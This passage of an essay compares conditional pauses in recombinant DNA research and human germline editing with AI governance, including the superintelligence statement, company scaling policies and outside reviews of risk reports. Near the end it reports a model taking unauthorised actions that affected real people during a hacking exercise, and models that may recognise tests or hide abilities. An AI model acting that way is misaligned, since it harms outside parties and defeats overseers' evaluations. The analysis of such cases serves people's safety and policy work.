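Specialists rejected his reading as soon as they saw the details. David Liu of Harvard asked him what unmet need these patients had, and he had no good answer, because a father with HIV can have uninfected children without editing. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing expert who read the manuscript, saw at once that the edits varied from cell to cell and that the DNA had unintended changes elsewhere. A competent reviewer would have noticed both problems before the pregnancy.

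He Jiankui had also told several well-known American scientists about his plans. They disapproved but did not stop him, and Musunuru remarked that there was no police force to call. The criteria had failed to prevent the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, after the children were born.

The Center for Genetics and Society accused the summit organisers of "complicity", arguing that He Jiankui had taken the academies' recommendations as permission to proceed. The accusation is harsh, because by any fair reading he did not meet the criteria in the 2017 report. But when nobody is assigned to judge whether criteria have been met, a determined researcher is more likely to decide for himself that he has met them.

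### Criteria or a moratorium

The Hong Kong organisers condemned the experiment but left the rule unchanged. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they said that clinical use was still irresponsible, but that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. They refused to call for a moratorium. Baltimore, again the chairman, told reporters that "draconian bans would be antithetical to the goals of science". Alta Charo, a bioethicist on the committee, thought the failure was He Jiankui's and not the scientific community's. Feng Zhang of MIT, who had helped develop CRISPR, called for a moratorium as the summit opened, but said afterwards that he agreed with its outcome.

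Zhang changed his mind again within months, and in March 2019 he was one of 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries who called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical germline editing. Berg, Baylis, Eric Lander and Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, all members of the 2015 committee, also signed. The group wanted every country to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, and suggested five years, but did not ask for a treaty. After that period, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally for a couple of years, assessed it openly and found broad consensus among its own people.

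Baltimore and Doudna did not sign the call for a moratorium. Opponents worried that it would be hard to lift and that patients with inherited diseases would wait longer than necessary. They also doubted that it would stop anyone. Chinese guidelines had already forbidden implanting edited embryos, and He Jiankui had ignored them.

The last objection is sound, but it applies equally to published criteria. One advantage of a moratorium over such criteria is that no scientist can claim to have satisfied it. He Jiankui could argue in 2018 that he had followed the published criteria, but under the moratorium proposed in 2019 he would have had to argue that the rule did not apply to him.

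| Statement | How long clinical use was to wait | What would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit | No set period | Safety and efficacy resolved; broad societal consensus; regulatory oversight |
| 2018 summit | No set period | Risks addressed; independent oversight; compelling medical need; no reasonable alternative; long-term follow-up; attention to societal effects |
| 2019 call | A fixed period, perhaps five years | A national decision after public notice, open assessment and broad consensus in that country |
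| 2023 summit | No set period | Reasonable standards of safety and efficacy; legal approval; rigorous oversight |
| 2025 call | Ten years | The date |

The organisers of the third summit, in London in March 2023, wrote that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". The summits had dropped broad societal consensus as a condition by 2018, and by 2023 legal approval had in effect replaced it. Outsiders can check whether a parliament has passed a law, whereas nobody had found a way to measure consensus. But one country's parliament cannot decide on behalf of the others, and the 2015 committee had observed that the human genome "is shared among all nations".

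In May 2025 several organisations of cell and gene therapy researchers and companies, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, asked for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Many of their members treat patients with edits that the patients' children will not inherit. Scientists in that field had worried since 2015 that a scandal over embryos would turn the public against all gene editing, so the organisations had a commercial reason for caution as well as an ethical one.

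By then private investors were funding work on embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced later in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million for its research, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was one of its backers. Manhattan Genomics, another American start-up, had similar aims. Preventive promised not to attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed the technique was safe.

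None of this breached the summit statements, which encouraged laboratory research. But it shows how a rule against proceeding until two conditions are met can lead to work on only one of them. Companies have a strong reason to fund research on safety and will produce most of the evidence about it, but no investor gains from finding out whether society agrees. If the safety data ever look good, companies will be able to say that the safety condition is met, while societal agreement will be roughly where it was in 2015.

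### The same two conditions for superintelligence

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute published its statement on superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". These conditions closely match those of the 2015 summit, and in 2023 the institute had named changes to the human germline as a precedent.

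The signatories disagree about what kind of rule this is. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Stuart Russell as saying it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both descriptions fit, because the prohibition lasts until its conditions are met, with no end date and no one named to judge whether they have been. It is a safety requirement that would act as a ban if nobody could satisfy it.

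It is also harder to tell what the prohibition covers. Implanting an embryo is a single act, but no single act turns an ordinary AI model into one that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", the signatories' definition of superintelligence. As with the 2023 letter, a developer can't know in advance whether a training run will cross the line. In the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi, a signatory, reads the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. That reading is sensible, but it makes compliance depend on a probability that experts disagree widely about, rather than on what a company did.

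The same post records an exchange with Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that people should never build superintelligence. He objected to the "until" clause because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that campaigners had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

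Ball has a point about evidence. Scientists can learn a lot about embryo editing without taking the prohibited step, by studying mice and embryos that they never implant. Most evidence about the safety of a superintelligent system would have to come from weaker systems, and scientists would have to agree that it applies to the superintelligent one. Tegmark's answer is a fair defence of campaigning, since people can agree on a goal before they work out the details. But a goal without details isn't a condition for resuming, so the signatories cannot claim both that they left the policy open and that developers would know when they could proceed.

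Public support is the easier condition to measure. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark inferred from the second figure that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because somebody can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to win. The poll also covered only one country, and the signatories did not say what percentage would count as strong buy-in. They could easily have set one, which would have given the statement one condition that outsiders could check.

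### One threshold, worked through

AI companies instead made their own rules conditional. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of an announcement that February, the company's original policy rested on "conditional, or if-then, commitments". When a model passed a capability threshold, the company had to have the matching safeguards in place. One of its current thresholds, on the automation of AI research, is exact but still takes much judgement to apply.

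Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company reaches this threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI capabilities improve at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

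The company gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. If developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and get three times as much out of each unit, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so the effective scale would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

This test is hard to meet. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of efficiency gains in one year. An AI system that doubled the pace of efficiency research would produce a 9-fold efficiency gain and a total gain of 27-fold (3 × 9). That is one and a half times the normal pace of overall progress, which is still below the threshold.

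The arithmetic is clear, but nobody can observe one of its inputs, the progress Anthropic would have made without significant help from AI. The company has to compare its actual progress with that, and also with the fastest progress it has made over at least three generations of models without such help. It then has to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computers. In August 2026 the company reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure effective scale precisely enough to distinguish the two.

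Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgement. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to oversee its mission, receive the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if the company justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that other developers create anyway. An outside reviewer must examine the company's risk report if a model has crossed the research threshold and the report's public version omits important information.

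Even Anthropic's own experts express much of their risk assessment in words rather than numbers. The misalignment section of the company's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on claims such as that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes but is not independent, because Claude is the model being assessed.

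### How the promises changed

The requirements on a company that crosses a threshold have become less strict. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. In effect, this if-then commitment contained an until rule, because a company without adequate safeguards would have had to stop until it had them.

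The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the research threshold, the company promises to pursue ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive logs of AI development and have AI search them for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, look for holes in its own safeguards, and publish its findings. Its recommendations for the industry are much tougher. A developer should be able to argue strongly that nobody could cause a catastrophe with the model, including a government that stole it or the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

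Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem, in which a developer that stopped alone would let more careless ones set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

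Other companies had already allowed for this. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, sorted risks into four levels and barred further development of any model that remained at the highest level after safeguards. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the categories of risk it tracks and kept two levels, "high" and "critical". It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce any adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

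Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That September it extended the framework to models that manipulate people or resist being shut down, but its commitment to act on the dangers it listed remained conditional.

The reasoning behind these clauses is easy to follow, but every company can use it. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9 per cent, and if one company stops, it falls to 3.9 per cent. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would remove only about a fifth of the risk. If all five continue for that reason, the risk stays at 4.9 per cent.

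A clause that depends on competitors can also call for more caution. In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. Two companies that both adopted this second policy could hold each other to a high standard, but only if each were confident that the other was complying. The promise to delay will rarely apply because, by Amodei's account, rivals are seldom more than a few months apart.

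### What happened when companies reached their thresholds

Some of these conditions have now been applied. Anthropic's record is the most detailed, partly because the company publishes a history of its policy with every change marked. In that history, Anthropic (2026) admits to several early lapses, none of which it thought serious. The table also includes one case from OpenAI and one pause that no threshold had triggered.

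| When | What the company found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| By October 2024, Anthropic | It had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
| May 2025, Anthropic | It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons | Released the model with stronger safeguards |
| July 2025, OpenAI | ChatGPT agent might have "high" capability in biology | Released it with the safeguards for that level, as a precaution |
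| February 2026, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold, but this was becoming hard to establish | Released the model and published a report on the risk of sabotage |
| Summer 2026, Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of two incidents | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks |
| November 2026, Anthropic | It had reached the research threshold, judging by what it expected of future models | Said that it was evaluating the implications |

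In the cases involving a threshold, the companies added safeguards or reports and released the model. That is how an if-then commitment should work when the safeguards are good enough. But in May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also changed the standard it was about to apply, excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to withstand. The company called the revision minor, and it may have been realistic, since few organisations can defend themselves against their own most skilled staff. Still, outsiders cannot know whether Anthropic would have met the original standard in time.

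The six-month interval between tests is easier to defend, since Anthropic rightly argued that rushed tests are poor tests. But it had also promised to test early enough that a model would not cross a threshold before the next round, even if its effective scale grew sixfold. It gave up that margin too, because it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its methods. In both cases, the company found that it did not know how to do what it had promised.

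According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, the long pause in training instead followed incidents that Anthropic had reported in late July, and OpenAI had already revealed a similar pause. Both companies stopped because something had gone wrong, rather than because a model had passed a threshold set in advance. An incident is easier to recognise than a threshold, but it is a worse trigger because it comes after the failure.

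On 26 October Anthropic warned investors, in the filing for its public offering, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it published its assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the research threshold. The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

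Both statements can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed acceleration. This is a good feature, since by the time test results show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already over. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and the company removed its forecasts from what METR was allowed to publish. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. A company that misleads investors in such a filing faces legal liability, which may be why investors received the clearest statement of where the company stood.

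Twenty days later Amodei announced the delay to the next model and the 14-day wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Those are two of the areas in which the policy requires more work at the research threshold. The threshold may have prompted the delay, but Amodei did not say so, and the policy did not require him to delay anything. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the commitment changed what the company did.

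### What a usable condition needs

The 1974 letter was also vague about what would end the deferral. Its signatories had a date for a meeting, and the deferral would remain if that meeting reached no decision. The fifth premise is therefore only half true of the biologists, who knew when somebody would decide but not what evidence would be enough.

The genome-editing summits show that setting a date for review is not enough. At each summit, in 2015, 2018 and 2023, the organisers reviewed the evidence and decided against proceeding with heritable editing. Baltimore chaired the first two. The participants at Asilomar in 1975 controlled the experiments in question, so they could let some resume under light precautions and others under heavy ones. The summits had no authority over a scientist in Shenzhen. Nor could they recommend a graded return to work, because a child, unlike a laboratory bacterium,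 cannot be weakened as a precaution. The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025, by contrast, would end in 2035 whether or not anyone had learned enough by then.

A usable condition needs a deadline for the decision, a test that could come out either way, a judge who does not gain from the result, and a default if the judge can't decide. For the most serious hazards, work should probably stay stopped by default, because the developer is the one who can produce the missing evidence. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a definite end but no test, so the company can use the new model once the wait is over, whatever it has found. Its research threshold does include a test, but the company makes the decision itself.

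Combining the two would be fairly simple. A company could agree not to use a new model to build its successor until a named evaluator had reported on published tests. The report would be due within 60 days, and the wait would continue if the results were unclear. This would burden companies more than a fixed wait, since they could not know how long it would last, and evaluators would come under pressure to hurry. Anthropic's experience with rushed tests suggests that 60 days would sometimes be too short.

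AI companies have said that no single developer can decide who judges whether the conditions for proceeding have been met. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a credible pause would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", the company warned. OpenAI wrote that same week that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These positions are compatible, and both are reasons not to rely on company policies for long.

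Any condition will also need revising. Nobody in 2023 could have described exactly what a dangerous model would look like, and Anthropic was still correcting its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026. The biologists expected to make revisions and called all their containment levels interim. The NIH later relaxed those levels after a public committee voted, based on evidence that anyone could read. Anthropic is as open about the wording of each change, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose the changes and its board approves them. Requiring an evaluator to agree before a company loosens a threshold would make the company's promise harder to escape and would still let it correct its mistakes.

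## What follows from the recombinant DNA harms that never came

The NIH relaxed its containment levels because biologists had learned that the hazard was small. This complicates the sixth premise of the argument from Asilomar, that the restraint proved worthwhile. Twenty years after the 1975 conference, Berg and Singer wrote that biologists had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments without incident, and that nobody had documented a hazard to public health. Some conclude that the biologists frightened themselves over nothing and that AI researchers are now doing the same, while others think the biologists handled an uncertain technology well and that AI researchers should copy them.

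### Watson's regret and Berg's defence

James Watson signed the 1974 letter but, as Grace puts it, "soon firmly changed his mind". His later complaint that the affair was a "tactical mistake" suggests he regretted the politics as much as the biology. He was right about the microbes, but he made up his mind before anyone had tested the hazard, so his example is weak evidence that the others should have known better.

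Berg and Singer concede a good deal to him. They recall that some people in the 1970s were certain that the research risked disaster, while others relied on intuition and expertise to argue that it posed no risk at all. They write that the second group was correct. But they defend the procedure of starting with strict rules and loosening them as knowledge accumulated. On this view, the precautions were sensible even though there turned out to be little to prevent, because nobody knew that when the rules began.

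Fredrickson wrote that anyone judging the conference should ignore both the harms that never appeared and the "bottomless cornucopia" of knowledge that the technique produced. That is the right rule for deciding whether the scientists of 1975 acted reasonably. Grace tentatively thinks they did, since most of the relevant scientists thought the concern worth acting on, and a person can reasonably urge caution without believing that disaster is more likely than not. But someone deciding how seriously to take the next warning needs to know how the last one turned out.

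Both lessons appear in the debate over AI. Michael Rogers, who reported on the 1975 conference, took comfort in 2023 from how slowly the feared powers of genetics had arrived. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri treats the biologists' graded rules as proof that safety controls need not hold back science. The biotechnology company Asimov includes large language models among the inventions that make the conference's legacy "worth revisiting".

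Berg was less confident that anyone could repeat it. In a passage that Asimov quotes, Berg said about 25 years after the conference that the biologists had settled the matter before lasting opposition could form, and that he did not expect this to be possible with newer technologies. According to Distillations, he did not want to answer when asked whether he regretted raising the alarm.

### How biologists learned that the hazard was small

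The lack of known accidents is weak evidence of safety, because a microbe that made a few people slightly ill might have gone unnoticed and laboratories were taking precautions throughout. Expert reviews and experiments, most of them done between 1977 and 1979, provide better evidence.

Susan Wright's history of the controversy, *Molecular Politics*, discusses three meetings on the risks, at Bethesda in Maryland, Falmouth in Massachusetts and Ascot in England. At Falmouth in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease thought that inserted DNA could not turn the K-12 strain of *E. coli* into the cause of an epidemic. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive in the intestine, usually attach itself to the wall, do damage there and then spread to other people. Those abilities depend on many genes. K-12, after decades in the laboratory, lacked several of them, and one foreign gene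 would not supply all that was missing.

At Ascot in January 1978, virologists considered the 1974 letter's type 2 experiments, which put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They concluded that viral DNA inside K-12 was no more dangerous than the virus it came from, and usually less so. Some experimental evidence already supported this. *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli* (Szeto, Hamer and colleagues, 1977) reported that bacteria copied the DNA of a plant virus faithfully, but the resulting plasmid did not infect test plants.

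The polyoma tests came closest to the accident that Robert Pollack had feared in 1971, in which a laboratory worker swallows bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus. Polyoma is a mouse virus that can cause tumours in rodents. Mice catch it easily and then produce antibodies, so researchers can detect an infection even in an animal that looks healthy. A group at the NIH led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, who had attended the 1975 conference, proceeded as follows:

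1. They joined the complete DNA of the virus to a plasmid, or to the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, and grew it in weakened *E. coli*.
2. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others.
3. They later checked the animals' blood for antibodies to polyoma.
4. They compared the results with what the virus itself, and its bare DNA, did to mice.

*Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that injected viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, though a thousandth of a microgram or less was typically enough to infect them. Mice that swallowed microgram quantities of the DNA, at least 1,000 times as much, did not become infected.

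The group published the main results in *Science* in March 1979. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not catch polyoma. Some injected material infected mice, chiefly when it contained two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, from which a cell can recover one complete copy. That material was still far less infectious than the virus itself.

This result is much stronger evidence than a lack of accidents because the researchers tried to produce the harm. They used a complete tumour virus, a species that catches it easily and a sensitive test for infection. Biologists also learned in these years that species exchange DNA in nature, which made the new combinations seem less unnatural.

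Wright thinks the risk assessors designed the tests partly to reassure the public. The environmental magazine Grist quotes remarks she found in the transcript of a planning meeting. One participant said using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would go "politically in the wrong direction". Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also reports that even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, that no major journal published this result, and that the NIH told a 1979 press conference that the research was "perfectly safe".

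The complaint about publication looks overstated, since the NIH group reported its tumour tests on hamsters in *Science* that September. The complaint about design is stronger, because a reassuring result with a weak laboratory strain is little evidence about the risk from a hardier bacterium, and no evidence about the risk from someone who sets out to make a dangerous one. Biologists could reasonably conclude that K-12 carrying almost any DNA was safe, but the claim that "this form of research is perfectly safe" went well beyond that.

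The tests also cannot explain the first relaxation of the rules, which the NIH issued in January 1979, two months before the main results appeared in print. The expert reviews probably had more influence on that decision, and they relied on the judgement of people who mostly wanted the work to go ahead.

### What one false alarm is worth

An invented example shows how much a false alarm should affect people's response to the next alarm. Suppose scientists' alarms about new technologies turn out to be real either 10 per cent or 50 per cent of the time, and we think the two rates equally likely. The next alarm then has a 30 per cent chance of being real.

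Now suppose tests show that one alarm was false. That would happen 90 per cent of the time if the lower rate were correct and 50 per cent of the time if the higher one were. The odds therefore shift to 90:50 in favour of the lower rate, and the chance that the next alarm is real falls to about 24 per cent.

If we know only that no harm occurred, the precautions may be the reason. Suppose they would have stopped 80 per cent of real harms. The chance of seeing no harm was then 98 per cent at the lower rate and 90 per cent at the higher one, so the absence of harm is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

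| What we learn about one alarm | Odds, lower rate to higher rate | Chance that the next alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50:50 | 30% |
| Tests show that it was false | 90:50 | 24% |
| No harm occurred; precautions would have stopped half of real harms | 95:75 | 28% |
| No harm occurred; precautions would have stopped 80 per cent of real harms | 98:90 | 29% |
| Tests show that it was real | 10:50 | 43% |

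By itself, the absence of epidemics justifies a drop of a point or two. The polyoma tests and the expert reviews justify something closer to the full drop to 24 per cent, at least for accidents with K-12. Sceptics about AI would therefore make a stronger case by citing the experiments than by citing the decades without an epidemic.

Even the full drop might not change what anyone should do. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would stop 80 per cent of a harm costing 10. It is worth taking whenever the chance of a real hazard is above 12.5 per cent (1 ÷ 8). With these numbers, it would take five false alarms in a row to bring the chance below that, to 12 per cent. Different starting rates would give different figures, but a single false alarm is rarely enough to justify ignoring the next alarm.

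### Which other alarms to count

The example assumes that alarms about DNA and AI belong to the same pool. The choice of other cases for the pool can affect the estimate more than recombinant DNA does. In June 1974, a few weeks before the biologists' letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. If we add that real alarm to the false one about DNA, the chance that the next alarm is real rises to about 39 per cent, higher than before we counted either.

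A defender of the Asilomar analogy might count only scientists' warnings about their own field, which would exclude Molina and Rowland's. That rule would still include human embryo editing, where He Jiankui's experiment bore out scientists' earlier doubts about safety.

Biologists also had reason to take laboratory infections seriously before 1974. Fredrickson mentions that Berg, while reconsidering his tumour-virus experiment in 1971, visited an NIH building dedicated to scientists who had caught fatal diseases through their work. SV40, the virus in that experiment, had already reached the public through some batches of polio vaccine, and a survey in 1961–62 found antibodies to it in many of the people vaccinated.

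Other cases remain unsettled. A 2012 paper showed that four mutations could make H5N1 bird flu a deadly pathogen in ferrets. Asimov treats limits on access to such knowledge as a key protection. If no outbreak follows, nobody will know whether the limits prevented one.

Asimov's researchers had an easier case. They had engineered microbes to make benzylamine, an ingredient of a powerful explosive, and asked outside consultants what kept people from making such explosives illegally. The chemical was already cheap and easy to buy online. The obstacle was turning it into an explosive, and the microbes didn't help with that. The researchers could therefore establish that the alarm was false by reasoning about what prevented misuse, without waiting for an accident.

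The opioid-making yeast may be the most useful comparison for AI. Its tiny yields reassured its makers in 2015, but a company that the lead scientist co-founded now makes thebaine, one of the opioids, on a commercial scale. Asimov still thinks the danger is small, because the process is proprietary and the factory is secure, but the original reason for reassurance no longer applies. AI models improve in a similar way, so an alarm that is false for one generation may be true for the next. By contrast, the verdict of the late 1970s lasted in large part because the E. coli strain K-12 stayed feeble.

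### What the caution cost

If there was almost no danger, most of the time and money spent on the precautions was wasted, though nobody seems to have calculated how much. The deferral was short, but Fredrickson dates the first substantive relaxation of the Asilomar agreements to the end of 1978. Biologists therefore worked under strict rules for almost four years, and some had to wait for weakened strains or special laboratories. The polyoma tests needed a maximum-containment laboratory, so the rules also slowed the collection of evidence for relaxing them.

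The earliest delay is easier to measure. If Janet Mertz would otherwise have copied a foreign gene in bacteria in summer 1972, Berg's caution delayed gene cloning by about nine months, until Cohen and Boyer succeeded.

The effect on medicine is unclear. Berg and Singer write that useful products took longer than expected because the experiments were harder than scientists had thought, and that the number of products grew steadily only from the mid-1980s. Diabetics meanwhile had insulin from pigs and cattle, so a year's delay would have mattered far less for them than for patients who needed a drug with no substitute.

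The recombinant DNA controversy also did harm that had nothing to do with experiments. Fredrickson cites "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" between scientists and the public. Baltimore told Grace that worry about weapons made with recombinant DNA had probably distracted people from natural germs, which he thought were still the more effective weapons.

Asilomar also taught molecular biologists to handle microbes properly, which Berg and Church considered among the conference's most important results. Berg thought the scientists' openness had earned them public trust that they would have lost if someone else had raised the alarm. Better laboratory training is useful even if the feared microbe never appears. Likewise, secure computers and working monitors would be useful in AI even if the danger were imaginary, whereas a delay in training models would be worth little.

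### Could a test settle a feared AI hazard?

The polyoma tests were convincing because the researchers could stage the accident they feared, and because neither the mice nor the bacteria could tell they were being tested. The researchers also used the same strain as other laboratories, and any biologist could interpret the results. AI evaluators seldom have all of these advantages.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the most detailed attempt by an AI company to show that a feared hazard is small. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it ran to 186 pages and raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's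 internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

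The Falmouth specialists reasoned similarly when they trusted K-12 because it lacked the means to cause an epidemic. But this reasoning holds only while the organism or model remains too weak to cause the harm. In June, METR (2026) had already run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on background trends and information from Anthropic.

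Unlike a bacterium, an AI model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may notice tests more often than it believes, that they may have stronger hidden abilities, and that their capabilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale. Any of these could produce a reassuring result from a dangerous model.

Researchers can partly check for this. The NIH group knew that its test could detect an infection because the virus itself infected mice. AI developers can likewise deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether their methods catch it. Anthropic used evidence from adversarial training of this kind, but concluded from it only that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment was "somewhat unlikely". A planted fault is an imperfect substitute for an accidental one because the developers choose what it looks like.

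Outsiders have less evidence to examine than biologists did. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several plausible ways, so publishing all of it would not have settled the matter.

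Tests can more easily confirm an AI hazard than rule one out. In a hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were switched off, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. Still, the result is the opposite of the polyoma group's, and people who warn about AI agents can now point to a demonstrated harm, as the biologists of 1974 could not.

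Narrower questions may have firmer answers. Evaluators could test whether a particular open-weight model can guide a novice through making a particular pathogen, and other laboratories could repeat the test on the same model. A negative result would hold only until somebody trained the model further, so the evaluators would have to try that too.
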